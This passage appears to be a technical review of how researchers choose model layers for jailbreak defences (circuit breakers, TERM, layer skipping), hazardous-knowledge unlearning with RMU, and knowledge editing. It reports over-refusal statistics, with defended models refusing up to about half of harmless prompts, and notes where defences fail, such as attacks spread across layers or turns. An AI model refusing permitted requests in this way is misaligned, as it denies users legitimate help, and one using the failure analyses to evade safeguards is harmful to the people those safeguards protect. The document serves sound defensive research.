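A model that refuses a plainly worded harmful request may still answer the same request when a jailbreak disguises it. Some defences therefore act on the model's internal states while it processes the request or generates the answer. They can require up to three choices of layer: where to read the state, where to change it and, if the defence involves training, which layers' weights to update. A layer that suits one purpose may be a poor choice for another.

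### Circuit breakers

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, train a model so that its internal states are disrupted when it begins to produce harmful text. They reason that many different jailbreaks lead to the same kinds of harmful answer, so a defence that disrupts the states behind those answers doesn't need to recognize each attack.

The training data come in two sets. One contains harmful answers, and for models that already refuse well, the researchers leave out the requests so that refusal doesn't get in the way. The other, the retain set, contains ordinary conversations and other text on which the model should stay the same. At each target layer, the method compares the state h′(l) of the model in training with the state h(l) of a frozen copy of the original:

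rerouting loss = max(0, cos(h(l), h′(l))) on harmful text

retain loss = ‖h(l) − h′(l)‖ on retained text

The rerouting loss reaches zero once the new state is perpendicular to the old one, and the retain loss is zero only if the state hasn't changed. Training minimizes a weighted sum of the two, with nearly all the weight on rerouting at first and equal weights by the end.

Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B both have 32 layers. In each, the target layers are 10 and 20, and the updated layers are 0 to 20. Layers 21 to 31 keep their original weights, but on harmful text they now receive unfamiliar states, and the model tends to produce a refusal or nonsense. Across ten test conditions, most of them jailbreaks, average compliance with harmful requests fell from 38.1% to 3.8% in Llama and from 76.7% to 9.8% in Mistral. Scores on general ability fell by less than 1%. *Reference-Grafting Matches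 Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) notes that stronger attacks in later work have weakened the defence.

Zou and colleagues chose their training settings using attacks from the validation part of HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, but they give no specific reason for choosing layers 10 and 20. The ablations they describe compare training data and loss functions. For a model that takes images as well as text and is built on a Mistral-7B model, they targeted only layer 16 and updated layers 14 to 16. Compliance under an attack that alters the image fell from 91.0% to 14.3%. The attacks and data differ too much to show which layers work better, but the method evidently doesn't depend on targeting layers 10 and 20.

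To see what training had changed, the researchers gave the trained Llama the opening words of a harmful answer and compared its states with those of the original model. The states were nearly the same at layer 5 but diverged sharply from layer 10 onwards. This confirms that the training worked as intended, but it isn't evidence that the model begins to process harmful content at layer 10, because the rerouting loss acts directly on that layer. If the researchers had targeted layer 14 instead, the divergence might have begun there.

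The same study tested probes as an alternative to changing the states. A probe checked every token of the answer, and if it flagged one, a refusal message replaced the answer. The cut-off was set so that the probe refused harmless requests about as often as the circuit-broken model did. On Llama, a small neural network probe cut the average attack success across five kinds of test from 32.6% to 6.8%, compared with 3.1% for rerouting. The attacker in these tests didn't know about the probe, so the comparison favours the probe. The probe read layer 16 in Mistral and the final layer in Llama, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The final layer can be a good place for a probe to read, even though it would make little sense as a target for rerouting, which relies on later layers to turn a disrupted state into a failed answer.

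### Later layers, and the cost in refusals

*Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety* varies the layers for a similar kind of training. Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues (2025) call the choice non-trivial and note that earlier work on changing activations has used early, middle, late and all layers. Their loss, slightly simplified, is

L = ½‖v_s‖ − α‖v_u‖ − β · similarity + γ · KL

Here v_s is the change in the model's state on safe text, and v_u is the change on unsafe text. The similarity term pushes the states for different unsafe prompts to be more alike, so that the model refuses consistently. The KL term keeps the model's outputs on safe prompts close to the original ones. Yousefpour and colleagues expected the middle and later layers to work best because they thought those layers generate the output. Their best results came from layer 20 and above.

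This doesn't show that circuit breakers should have used later layers, because the loss is different too. The rerouting loss depends only on the angle between two states, whereas this one rewards distance, which tends to grow with the norm of the residual stream. The best layer could therefore differ between the two losses, even in the same model. The position within a layer mattered less than the choice of layer. The researchers tried taking activations from several points inside each layer, before and after attention, and saw little variation.

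A defence that disrupts harmful states can also disrupt harmless ones that resemble them. On 500 ordinary requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations, circuit breakers raised Llama's refusal rate from 2.2% to 6.2%. Replies counted as refusals if they contained stock phrases or had unusually high perplexity, since a search for phrases alone would miss nonsensical replies. But ordinary requests are an easy test, and the retain set used in training included XSTest, a test for over-refusal.

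In a harder test, *X-Boundary* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adapted circuit breakers to attacks that spread a harmful request over several turns of conversation, then measured over-refusal on four sets of prompts. The table shows, in per cent, the success rate of one such attack, ActorAttack, and the over-refusal rate on two of the sets.

| Model | Defence | Attack success | XSTest refusals | PHTest refusals |
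|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | None | 58.5 | 6.8 | 13.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | Circuit breakers | 16.5 | 23.6 | 52.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | X-Boundary | 16.5 | 8.4 | 28.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 76.0 | 6.0 | 5.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Circuit breakers | 15.5 | 20.6 | 43.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | X-Boundary | 17.5 | 10.4 | 15.0 |
| Mistral-7B | None | 70.0 | 10.0 | 13.0 |
| Mistral-7B | Circuit breakers | 15.0 | 45.2 | 50.0 |
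| Mistral-7B | X-Boundary | 16.0 | 19.2 | 26.3 |

X-Boundary keeps the rerouting and retain losses and adds a third. Circuit breaking tends to move the state for a harmful request towards the refusal state. The added loss makes that refusal state perpendicular to the states for harmless questions on sensitive subjects, such as the health effects of a drug. Attack success stayed about the same as with circuit breakers, while XSTest refusals fell by half or more. Over-refusal therefore depends heavily on the training objective and data, so a high rate doesn't by itself mean that the target layers were wrong.

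Circuit breakers did better in *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025), where each model refused fewer harmless prompts with them than when it was trained directly to refuse. The rates with circuit breakers were 16.5% for Llama-3-8B, 17.0% for Llama-2-7B and 27.0% for Mistral-7B. Across these studies, models with circuit breakers refused between a few per cent and about half of harmless prompts, depending on the training data and the test. None of the studies plots this rate against the target layer.

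### Separating detection from intervention

TERM, a defence that needs no training, makes such a comparison possible because one layer can supply the warning signal while another receives the intervention. Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERM*, measure how widely each attention head spreads its attention over the K most recent tokens:

H = −(1 / log K) · Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

In this formula, pᵢ is the share of attention on token i. H is 0 if all the attention goes to one token and 1 if the head spreads it evenly. TERM averages H over the heads of the detection layer and compares its value during the answer with its value at the end of the prompt. It then rescales the difference and smooths it over time to give a signal C between 0 and 1. At the last eight token positions, TERM multiplies the intervention layer's update r (its attention and MLP outputs together) by a factor ω:

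ω = max(−1, 1 − βC)

h(l+1) = h(l) + ωr

When C is 0, the layer works normally. With the default β of 9, the model skips the layer's update when C is 1/9 and fully reverses it when C is 2/9 or more. The method has no refusal direction to add, so it can only weaken or reverse the layer's update.

Dang and colleagues varied the detection and intervention layers in Llama-3.1-8B, always intervening at or above the detection layer. They number layers from 1, so their layer 12 is layer 11 when counting from 0, and their layer 32 is the last. Each cell gives the percentage of attacks blocked, averaged over two kinds of jailbreak, followed by the percentage of XSTest prompts refused.

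| Detection layer | Intervene at 8 | At 12 | At 16 | At 24 | At 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 96.5 / 6.0 | 99.0 / 4.0 | 97.5 / 11.2 | 96.0 / 5.6 | 98.0 / 98.8 |
| 12 | – | 99.0 / 1.2 | 99.0 / 11.2 | 98.0 / 7.6 | 99.0 / 98.8 |
| 16 | – | – | 99.0 / 10.8 | 94.0 / 6.4 | 97.5 / 98.8 |
| 24 | – | – | – | 95.0 / 6.8 | 100.0 / 96.8 |
| 32 | – | – | – | – | 96.0 / 96.4 |

Without any defence, the model blocked about 60% of these attacks and refused 7.2% of the XSTest prompts. With interventions at layers 12, 16 and 24, it blocked 94–99% of the attacks and refused 1.2–11.2% of the XSTest prompts. With the intervention at layer 32, it blocked just as many attacks but answered almost no harmless prompts.

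The choice of layer has little effect on how many attacks are blocked, but a large effect on how many harmless prompts are refused. Choosing the setting with the highest blocking rate would be a mistake, because the only one that blocked 100% of attacks also refused 96.8% of harmless prompts. Even among the usable layers, refusals differ. Detecting at layer 12 and intervening at either layer 12 or layer 16 blocks 99% of attacks, but intervening at layer 16 refuses about nine times as many harmless prompts as intervening at layer 12, and more than the undefended model does.

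The scores don't show whether reversing layer 32's update makes the model refuse or breaks its output. An attack counts as blocked if the answer doesn't serve the harmful goal, and a harmless prompt counts as refused if the answer has no real substance. Nonsense would therefore count as a blocked attack or a refused harmless prompt every time. Broken output is a likely explanation at the last layer, because reversing its update changes the final state directly and no later layer can compensate. Counting coherent refusals separately from broken text would settle the question.

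Changing the detection layer had much less effect. For a fixed intervention layer, it moved XSTest refusals by at most 2.8 percentage points, or seven prompts out of 250. This fits poorly with how Dang and colleagues choose the detection layer. They look for layers where attention spread best separates harmful requests from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and in many models it does so almost perfectly over a wide range of layers. But harmful requests differ from maths problems in many ways besides harm, so a layer chosen this way may be good at recognizing arithmetic rather than harm. When the researchers replaced the maths problems with ordinary harmless instructions, separation fell close to chance at many layers.

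It is also unclear whether the signal detects jailbreaks. In a separate test, Dang and colleagues used a slightly modified version of C only to raise an alarm, with a cut-off meant to allow at most 5% false alarms. When high values triggered the alarm, it caught almost no jailbreak prompts within the first 32 steps of the answer. A version that realigned the direction of the signal caught 77%, which suggests that jailbreaks often have low values. The defence may therefore not work by intervening more strongly on jailbreaks. The researchers caution that C is a control signal, not a label of harm.

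The timing of the intervention still matters. Without the comparison with the prompt, TERM blocked 94% of attacks across seven kinds of jailbreak but refused 78% of harmless prompts on average across XSTest and a similar set, OKTest. Without the smoothing over time, it blocked 94% and refused 83%. These failures look much like the one at layer 32, although the intervention was still at layer 12. The number of tokens matters too. Changing the last 128 positions instead of the last eight raised XSTest refusals from 1.2% to 15.6% but barely affected blocking. High over-refusal can therefore come from a bad layer, bad timing or changing too many positions, and measuring only blocking would not detect any of these problems.

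The complete method, with both layers set to 12, blocked 97.0% of attacks across seven kinds, compared with 38.1% without a defence. The 1.2% refusal rate on XSTest is probably somewhat optimistic, because no other layer, strength or window size in the published comparisons did better on those same prompts. However, refusals were also low on OKTest, at 1.7%. Accuracy on school maths problems fell by 2.7 points. The tests didn't include attacks designed with knowledge of TERM.

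Averages also hide changes in both directions. In Qwen3-14B, TERM blocked 15.9% of attack prompts that had previously succeeded, but let through 8.6% that the model had previously blocked. It removed unnecessary refusals on 1.6% of harmless prompts and introduced them on 6.0%. A layer comparison should report these changes separately, because two layers with the same average could fail on different prompts.

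### Skipping the layers that separate jailbreaks

Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, use separability to decide which layers to leave out while the model runs. They collect states from jailbreak and harmless prompts at every layer, compress them into 20 features with tensor decomposition (a method for finding patterns in tables with more than two dimensions), and train a classifier for each layer. For a new prompt, the classifier at layer l estimates the probability p(l) that the prompt is a jailbreak. If p(l) is above 0.7, the model skips that layer:

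h(l+1) = h(l) if p(l) > 0.7

One test of skipping layers as a jailbreak defence used a Llama-3.1-8B model whose refusal behaviour had already been removed, so that existing refusals wouldn't obscure the result. Skipping whole layers stopped 78 of 100 jailbreaks and preserved normal answers to 94 of 100 harmless prompts. Skipping only the attention part stopped 61 and preserved 92.

Separability is a weak reason to skip a layer, just as a high probe score is a weak reason to expect a patch to work there. If layer 3 writes a signal in response to a phrase such as "you have no rules", jailbreaks may be separable at every later layer, and skipping layer 20 would leave that signal in place. Kadali and Papalexakis partly accept this, saying that high separability isn't evidence that a layer causes a jailbreak to succeed. They also found that jailbreaks became separable at early depths in all the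 models they examined.

Skipping a layer where jailbreaks stand out could make an aligned model less likely to refuse them, because that layer might help turn recognition into refusal. The experiment can't test this because its model had already lost its refusals.

The defence may work simply because its classifiers make the model skip more layers on jailbreak prompts than on harmless ones. Skipping enough layers, whichever they are, will spoil an answer, and the evaluation counts truncated, repetitive or incoherent answers to jailbreaks as successes for the defence. The results don't show how many of the 78 answers were incoherent, how many jailbreaks succeeded without the defence, or what happens if the model skips other layers. A matched control would use the same classifiers to decide when to intervene, then skip an equal number of layers chosen at random. If that stopped about as many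 jailbreaks, the benefit would come from detecting them and not from the choice of layers.

TERM provides some indirect evidence that skipping one well-separated layer isn't enough. When Dang and colleagues kept ω from going below zero, the strongest possible intervention was to skip the layer's update at recent tokens. Average blocking was then 41.7%, only slightly above the 38.1% of the undefended model. The two defences differ in model and in the number of layers they can skip, so skipping several layers could still have a larger effect.

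In many of the 22 jailbreaks that still succeeded, an instruction to adopt a persona appeared repeatedly throughout the prompt. Kadali and Papalexakis also point out that an attack can escape detection if its influence is spread over many layers and no single layer's score passes the 0.7 cut-off. Combining the scores from all layers might catch such an attack, but it would not show which layers to skip.

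Separability is a better reason to read a layer than to skip it, provided the classifier detects harm and not just the style of a jailbreak. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) tested for this with a defence that steers towards refusal only when a detector fires. The detector initially fired on 78% of harmless requests placed inside a jailbreak's wording. Once its training data included such prompts as harmless examples, it fired on none of them. When a detector passes this test, the system can refuse or stop the answer directly, as the probes in the circuit breaker study did, without finding layers whose removal happens to disrupt the answer.

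## Choosing layers for unlearning and knowledge editing

Circuit breakers leave a model's knowledge in place and disrupt the internal states that lead to a harmful answer. Unlearning aims to remove the knowledge itself, such as expertise about dangerous pathogens, while preserving the model's other knowledge. Knowledge editing, a related task, replaces one fact with another. One widely used unlearning method targets a single layer without first locating the knowledge, even though both tasks seem to require finding where the model stores it.

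### Representation misdirection

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), along with a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. RMU needs two collections of text. The forget text covers the hazardous subject, and the retain text, usually Wikipedia articles, stands for everything the model should keep. At the target layer l, training minimizes the sum of two losses:

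forget loss = ‖h′(l) − c·u‖² on forget text

retain loss = α · ‖h′(l) − h(l)‖² on retain text

Here h′(l) is the state in the model being trained, and h(l) is the state in a frozen copy of the original. The vector u has length 1 and a random direction, chosen once before training. c sets the length of the target vector for forget text, and α weights the retain loss.

The layers to update are chosen separately from the target layer. A common setting targets layer 7 and updates layers 5 to 7. Updating later layers would achieve nothing, because they can't affect the state at layer 7. The later layers keep their original weights, but on forget text they now receive almost the same meaningless vector whatever the text says. Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, argue that this makes the model less confident in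 every next token, so it gives wrong or nonsensical answers. In the 32-layer Zephyr-7B, RMU at layer 7 cut accuracy from 63.7% to 28.8% on the biology questions and from 43.5% to 28.8% on the cybersecurity questions. Guessing would score 25%. Accuracy on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, fell only from 58.1% to 56.8%.

*A Comprehensive Survey of Machine Unlearning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) classes RMU as localized parameter modification. The label fits in that RMU changes only a few layers, but it has no step that locates the hazardous knowledge. Researchers choose the target layer and the coefficient c by trying different values, so success at layer 7 isn't evidence that the model stores the knowledge there.

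### Why the same coefficient fails at deeper layers

Dang and colleagues tested RMU on Zephyr-7B with each target layer from 3 to 31, keeping the coefficient c at 6.5 and updating the target layer and the two below it each time. RMU worked at layers 3 to 10 but was ineffective from layer 11 upwards.

The norm of the residual stream, which grows with depth, helps explain the difference. If the updated layers add 6.5u to a state of norm 2 that is perpendicular to u, the result points within about 17 degrees of u. If the state has norm 30, the result turns only 12 degrees from its original direction. To reach the target in the second case, three layers would have to cancel nearly everything the earlier layers added. Dang and colleagues observed that in the early layers the norm for forget text started below c and grew towards it during training. In the later layers it started above c and stayed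 there, and the forget loss did not converge.

They also measured how sensitive the network is to noise. They added a fixed noise vector ξ to the average state for forget text and computed

Φ = ‖g(h + ξ) − g(h)‖² / ‖g(h)‖²

where g stands for the layers between the noise and the point of measurement. Φ fell with depth in Zephyr-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. Dang and colleagues conclude that later layers are more robust and need a larger c for the same disruption. But Φ could fall without any layer being more robust. If noise of norm 5 passes through unchanged, Φ is 0.25 where the state has norm 10 and 0.0025 where it has norm 100. The noise measurement may therefore be another view of norm growth, not a second explanation.

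Their mathematical analysis replaces the later layers with a linear approximation J and finds the coefficient at which swapping h for cu changes the later states least. Leaving out a small error term, it gives

c = (‖Jh‖ / ‖Ju‖) · cos(Ju, Jh)

They infer that a larger c is associated with closer alignment between the state and u, and measurements at layer 7 were consistent with this. However, they acknowledge that the formula doesn't give the best c for each layer. Minimizing the change in later states is also an odd goal for a method that works by changing them, so the measurements are better evidence than the derivation.

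### Scaling the vector to the layer

Dang and colleagues propose Adaptive RMU as a remedy. It replaces c with β‖h(l)‖, where h(l) is the original model's state. They set β to 5, so the target vector is always five times as long as the state it replaces. An engineer can tune one β instead of a new c for each layer. In Zephyr-7B, Adaptive RMU lowered average accuracy on the biology questions by 13.1% more than ordinary RMU did at layers 3 to 10, and by 15.6% more at layers 11 to 31.

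The table gives results for Adaptive RMU on three other models. Each cell gives accuracy on the biology questions, which should fall, followed by accuracy on MMLU, which should not.

| Target layer | Yi-6B | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 64.8 / 60.0 | 71.2 / 62.0 | 67.3 / 58.7 |
| 5 | 35.2 / 59.4 | 28.2 / 59.7 | 27.6 / 54.9 |
| 7 | 26.1 / 56.5 | 29.3 / 60.0 | 26.3 / 55.7 |
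| 8 | 63.3 / 59.9 | 33.7 / 60.1 | 24.5 / 47.3 |
| 11 | 27.4 / 48.1 | 64.9 / 61.3 | 27.6 / 35.1 |
| 17 | 30.3 / 45.4 | 35.5 / 61.3 | 27.4 / 56.7 |
| 21 | 41.0 / 59.3 | 33.7 / 60.8 | 42.0 / 58.1 |
| 25 | 39.2 / 59.4 | 69.6 / 61.9 | 57.5 / 58.6 |
| 31 | 64.8 / 60.1 | 70.4 / 62.1 | 66.0 / 58.2 |

Layer 7 worked in all three models, and so did some much deeper layers, such as layer 17 in Mistral-7B. But scaling didn't remove the effect of depth, since neither score changed much at layer 31. Training probably failed to move the state there, because a random vector at the last layer would have ruined the model's answers.

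Neighbouring layers also gave very different results. In Yi-6B, biology accuracy was 26.1% with layer 7 as the target, 63.3% with layer 8 and 26.2% with layer 9. In Llama-3-8B, it was 60.8% at layer 20, 33.7% at layer 21 and 59.3% at layer 22. Neighbouring layers share most of their residual stream, so where the knowledge is stored probably doesn't explain these jumps. Training may have failed at some layers with these settings. Repeating the training with other random vectors and values of β would show whether layer 8 of Yi-6B is really a bad target.

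Someone who checked only the biology score would also miss serious damage. By that score, unlearning works equally well at layers 11 and 17 of Mistral-7B, but targeting layer 11 cut the model's MMLU score to 35.1%.

### When the forget and retain texts overlap

The choice of retain text can matter more than the choice of layer. Dang and colleagues replaced the Wikipedia articles used as retain text with harmless papers and code from the same fields as the forget text. Adaptive RMU then left biology accuracy above 60% when applied at nearly every layer of Zephyr-7B. At layers 6 and 10, it brought biology accuracy below 30%, but MMLU accuracy also fell to about 30%.

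When the retain text comes from unrelated subjects, unlearning can damage subjects close to the target. Dang and colleagues tried removing economics, law and physics, using Wikipedia as the retain text. Unlearning at layer 7 lowered accuracy in economics from 58.0% to 27.0%, but it also lowered accuracy on the rest of MMLU from 58.9% to 39.4%.

Some later work therefore considers factors other than layer depth. In *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) compare activations on forget and retain text and give each dimension of the target vector its own strength. They report that this still works when the two texts share 20–30% of their content, whereas RMU and its adaptive version fail. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) distinguishes where a model stores knowledge from how much structure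 that knowledge shares with other knowledge. With the data and unlearning methods held fixed, models with less shared structure balanced forgetting and retention better under all three methods tested.

A longer target vector also makes the model less accurate when a question contains a term from the forget text. Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, replaced a wrong option in each MMLU question with "SARS-CoV-2", a term common in the forget text. Accuracy was 19.0% lower than the original model's after RMU and 30.2% lower after Adaptive RMU. The loss grew as they increased c or β. Because deeper layers need a larger c, they recommend targeting earlier layers. But they varied c only at layer 7. The loss may depend on the vector's length relative to the state's, in which case a larger c at a deeper layer need not do more harm.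 Running the same test at several layers with β fixed would help settle this.

### A gradient study that favours the middle

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, reach a different recommendation using gradients. At each training step they compute

G = ∇R · ∇L

where L is the unlearning loss and R is the model's prediction error on some set of text. If G is negative, a small step that reduces L makes predictions on that text worse. Ideally, G would be strongly negative for the text to be forgotten and zero or positive for all other text.

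They applied this to RMU in Llama-2-7B, using TOFU, a dataset of questions about fictitious authors. They read the state at layers 11, 22 and 33, where 33 is the state just before the output matrix. Targeting layer 33 made training unstable, and they recommend layer 22, which they describe as in the middle of the network. The results also depended on c, and some settings had the opposite effect from unlearning. Even at the better layers, G was about as negative for the other text as for the forget text. The analysis used the forget loss without RMU's retain loss, which makes this result less surprising.

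Adding a different penalty to protect other knowledge didn't solve the problem. In one test that targeted layer 21, a measure of how easily the forgotten answers could be extracted fell from 0.77 to 0, but the same measure for answers the model should have kept fell from 0.83 to 0.13.

This study never tested layer 7, so it doesn't establish that layer 22 is better. The tasks also differed, since Wang and colleagues removed invented profiles that the model had recently learned through fine-tuning, whereas Dang and colleagues removed subject knowledge from pretraining. Wang and colleagues also analyzed gradients throughout the network, while Dang and colleagues trained only three layers. If training can change every layer up to the target, it has more ways to shrink a long state, so a fixed c might work at greater depth. The only shared finding is that the last layers are poor targets.

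### Whether finding a fact shows where to edit it

Some editing methods begin by locating a fact. ROME, which changes one MLP weight matrix, normally edits layer 6 of GPT-J because layers around that depth had the largest average effect in causal tracing. Causal tracing is a form of activation patching that adds noise to the subject of a sentence, such as "Paris" in "Paris is located in". The effect is the share of the right answer's probability that returns when the researcher restores the MLP outputs of a few neighbouring layers.

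ROME edits succeed at nearly every layer of GPT-J, but an average could hide a pattern in individual facts. Perhaps a fact that tracing places at layer 17 is easier to change at layer 17. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J knew. For each fact, the researchers restored five layers at a time and took the largest effect at any token. They then made ROME replace the true answer with a false one at nine different layers, numbered from 1 to 28, and scored each edit by

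rewrite score = [p_after(false) − p_before(false)] / [1 − p_before(false)]

The size of a fact's tracing effect at a layer was a poor guide to how well editing that layer would change the fact. The correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was slightly negative at layer 6 (−0.13) and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer for the ROME edit alone explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. Tracing also located many facts in layers 1–3 or 16–20, but these facts could still be changed by editing within layers 4–9, the range that ROME and a related method usually edit.

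Two features of the design limit the conclusion. Average scores were high at every layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain, and much of the 94.7% probably reflects failed edits at the last layer. The method also locates facts by adding noise, which Zhang and Nanda found can exaggerate peaks. However, the researchers found much the same result with other editing methods, models, datasets and ways of tracing.

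They also tried four variations of the task: making the model respond to the normal prompt with the output it gives when noise is added to the subject, erasing a fact, strengthening it, and making the model give the right answer despite the noise. The last is the closest to what causal tracing measures, and it was the only one where tracing effects clearly predicted editing success. Even in that variation, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than choosing the layer from tracing results.

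### Tests of localization for unlearning

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) localizes facts more usefully, by distinguishing the components that look up a fact from those that turn it into an answer. Given an athlete's name, some MLPs add the athlete's sport to the residual stream, and later components read it and produce the word "basketball". Causal tracing measures effects on the output, so Guo and colleagues expected it to favour the later components, and expected edits there to leave the fact in the residual stream.

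The researchers used two procedures to find the lookup MLPs. For sports, they trained probes to predict an athlete's sport from each layer's state and chose the layers where accuracy rose fastest. Other facts have too many possible answers for such a probe, so they first found the components that directly affected the answer's score, then looked for the MLPs that contributed most to that score through those components.

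Guo and colleagues then fine-tuned only the chosen components in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. In most tests, they trained the models to replace correct answers with false ones. They compared training the lookup MLPs with training components chosen by causal tracing, components chosen at random, and the whole model. The lookup, tracing and random selections contained the same number of parameters. As another control, they trained randomly chosen MLPs to check whether any MLPs would work.

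They tested edited models with multiple-choice questions as well as the original prompts, and checked whether retraining on half the facts brought back the other half. These tests matter because knowledge that unlearning seemed to remove could often be recovered. Edits to the lookup MLPs held up best in both tests and had fewer side effects. Editing components chosen by causal tracing often did no better than training the whole model, which supports the earlier doubts about tracing.

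*LACUNA* (2026) reports a 2025 finding that success in unlearning isn't causally related to targeting the parameters that localization methods select. These methods score parameters by how much they seem to contribute to the knowledge. But nobody knows for certain which parameters store a given fact in an ordinary model, so there is no independent way to check the scores. Comparing the methods with each other would only show whether they agree. *LACUNA* therefore provides models in which the researchers fixed where the data would be stored before the model learned it.

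### How both findings can be right

The disagreement is partly about what counts as success. Suppose layer 5 looks up an athlete's sport and layer 20 turns it into an answer to "What sport does she play?" An edit at either layer could make the model answer "golf", so both would score the same on a test with that question. But after the edit at layer 20, the residual stream still contains "basketball", which other components might use to answer a multiple-choice question. After the edit at layer 5, every later component receives the new sport. Edits at different layers can therefore do equally well on one question but differ greatly in whether the change holds elsewhere.

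The studies also use "localization" to mean different things. Guo and colleagues identified the role of particular MLPs in recalling a fact, whereas causal tracing and parameter scores rank components by their apparent contribution. The failure of some rankings doesn't show that location is irrelevant, because a method can fail by targeting the wrong parameters even if the knowledge does have a location. The success of targeting lookup MLPs also doesn't validate other rankings. Guo and colleagues' evidence comes from short factual statements about sports and other subjects. Hazardous expertise involves many connected facts and skills, and may have no single lookup stage.

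*Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) uses evidence about where knowledge is stored as one input in choosing which parameters to update, and also examines whether that choice should change during unlearning. For an engineer using RMU, where the knowledge is stored may matter less than whether training can change the activations at the target layer without damaging the model's knowledge of related subjects.

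## Features that span several layers

A layer-by-layer search assumes that a feature, such as the recognition of a harmful request, belongs to some layers more than to others. Researchers can check this with sparse dictionaries that follow a single feature through many layers. These dictionaries show that many features are present at most depths, but they don't by themselves show which layers produce those features.

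### One feature, learned again at every layer

A sparse autoencoder represents each state at one layer as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. The residual stream carries forward whatever a layer writes, so an autoencoder trained at layer 11 will learn many of the same features as one trained at layer 10, though nothing in the training links the matching features.

*Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) uses a hypothetical case to show how training a separate autoencoder on each layer duplicates features. Two features are present at five consecutive layers, and the model combines them into a third feature, which is present at the last three of those layers. Separate autoencoders would list 13 features, most of them repeats. A crosscoder, a single dictionary trained on all five layers, would ideally need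 only three.

For each token, a crosscoder computes one list of feature activations z from the states at all the layers, then uses that list to reconstruct each state:

z = ReLU(Σ E(l) · h(l) + b)

ĥ(l) = D(l) · z + c(l)

Every layer has its own encoder E(l) and decoder D(l), and ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training minimizes

loss = Σ ‖h(l) − ĥ(l)‖² + λ · Σ zᵢ · [‖dᵢ(0)‖ + ‖dᵢ(1)‖ + …]

where dᵢ(l) is the decoder vector of feature i at layer l. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second keeps the number of active features small, and it charges each active feature for the total length of its decoder vectors. These lengths, plotted against depth, give a profile of where the feature is present. A feature with lengths 0, 1, 1 and 0 exists only at the middle two of four layers.

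This basic version is called acausal, because the state at layer 20 can help determine a feature that the crosscoder then uses to reconstruct layer 5. An acausal crosscoder is acceptable for describing states, but it can't trace causes, since nothing at layer 20 can affect layer 5. A weakly causal crosscoder computes each feature from only one layer and uses it to reconstruct only that layer and later ones. A strictly causal crosscoder also computes each feature from one layer's state, but uses it to predict what that layer and later ones add to the residual stream.

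### Profiles in an 18-layer model

Lindsey and colleagues trained an acausal crosscoder on all the layers of an 18-layer language model. They normalized the activations at each layer so that layers with longer vectors wouldn't dominate the loss. With the same total number of features, the crosscoder had a clearly lower loss than 18 separate autoencoders, which means the layers share a good deal of structure. But it needed about twice as much computation as the autoencoders to reach the same loss.

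In a random sample of 50 features, most had norms that peaked at one layer and faded on either side, sometimes abruptly but more often gradually. Many had substantial norms across most or all of the network. The researchers also tried restricting each feature to a window of neighbouring layers. The loss improved fairly evenly as they widened the window from one layer to all 18, so no particular width stood out as the natural span of a feature. If most features had been confined to stages of five or six layers, the improvement should have slowed once the window was that wide.

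The decoder vectors also changed direction with depth, though much less than chance would predict. They drifted substantially even across layers where the feature stayed strong. Some features persisted through the whole model while their directions changed rapidly. Lindsey and colleagues present all of this as preliminary.

In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) trained one sparse autoencoder on the states from every layer, treating each layer's state as a separate example. They expected a feature to switch on at some layer and stay on in later layers. Across 10 million tokens, individual features were active at many layers, but for a single token a feature was often active at only one layer, and that layer differed from token to token. The variance of a feature's depth was about a hundred times greater across tokens than within one.

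The two methods define a feature differently. A multi-layer autoencoder has only one direction per feature, so if the model rotates a feature between layers 8 and 9, the autoencoder may record one feature ending and another beginning. A crosscoder can follow the rotation because it groups directions that are active on the same inputs. But rotation may not explain the whole difference, since Lawson and colleagues also translated the states with the tuned lens, and this didn't obviously make features span more layers.

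Their result also points to a weakness of crosscoder profiles. A crosscoder gives each feature one activation per token and the same layer profile for every token. If a feature appeared at layers 4 to 8 for some prompts and at layers 12 to 16 for others, the fitted profile could cover both ranges, even though no prompt used both. An engineer who chose layer 14 from that profile would miss the feature in the first group of prompts.

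### Three explanations for a wide profile

A feature's profile may extend across several layers because one layer wrote it and the residual stream carried it forward, because several layers built it jointly, or because one layer formed it and later layers amplified it. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes persistence from joint formation. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that amplification could also produce the gradual profiles they observed.

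A made-up three-layer network shows why the profile can't settle the question. The table gives two coordinates for the part of the residual stream that represents harmfulness.

| | After layer 0 | After layer 1 | After layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written once | (5, 0) | (5, 0) | (5, 0) |
| Built jointly | (5, 0) | (4, 3) | (3, 4) |

Every vector in the table has length 5, so both features have the same flat profile. In the first row, the whole vector comes from layer 0. In the second, layer 1 adds (−1, 3) and layer 2 adds (−1, 1), so the second coordinate of the final vector comes entirely from those two layers.

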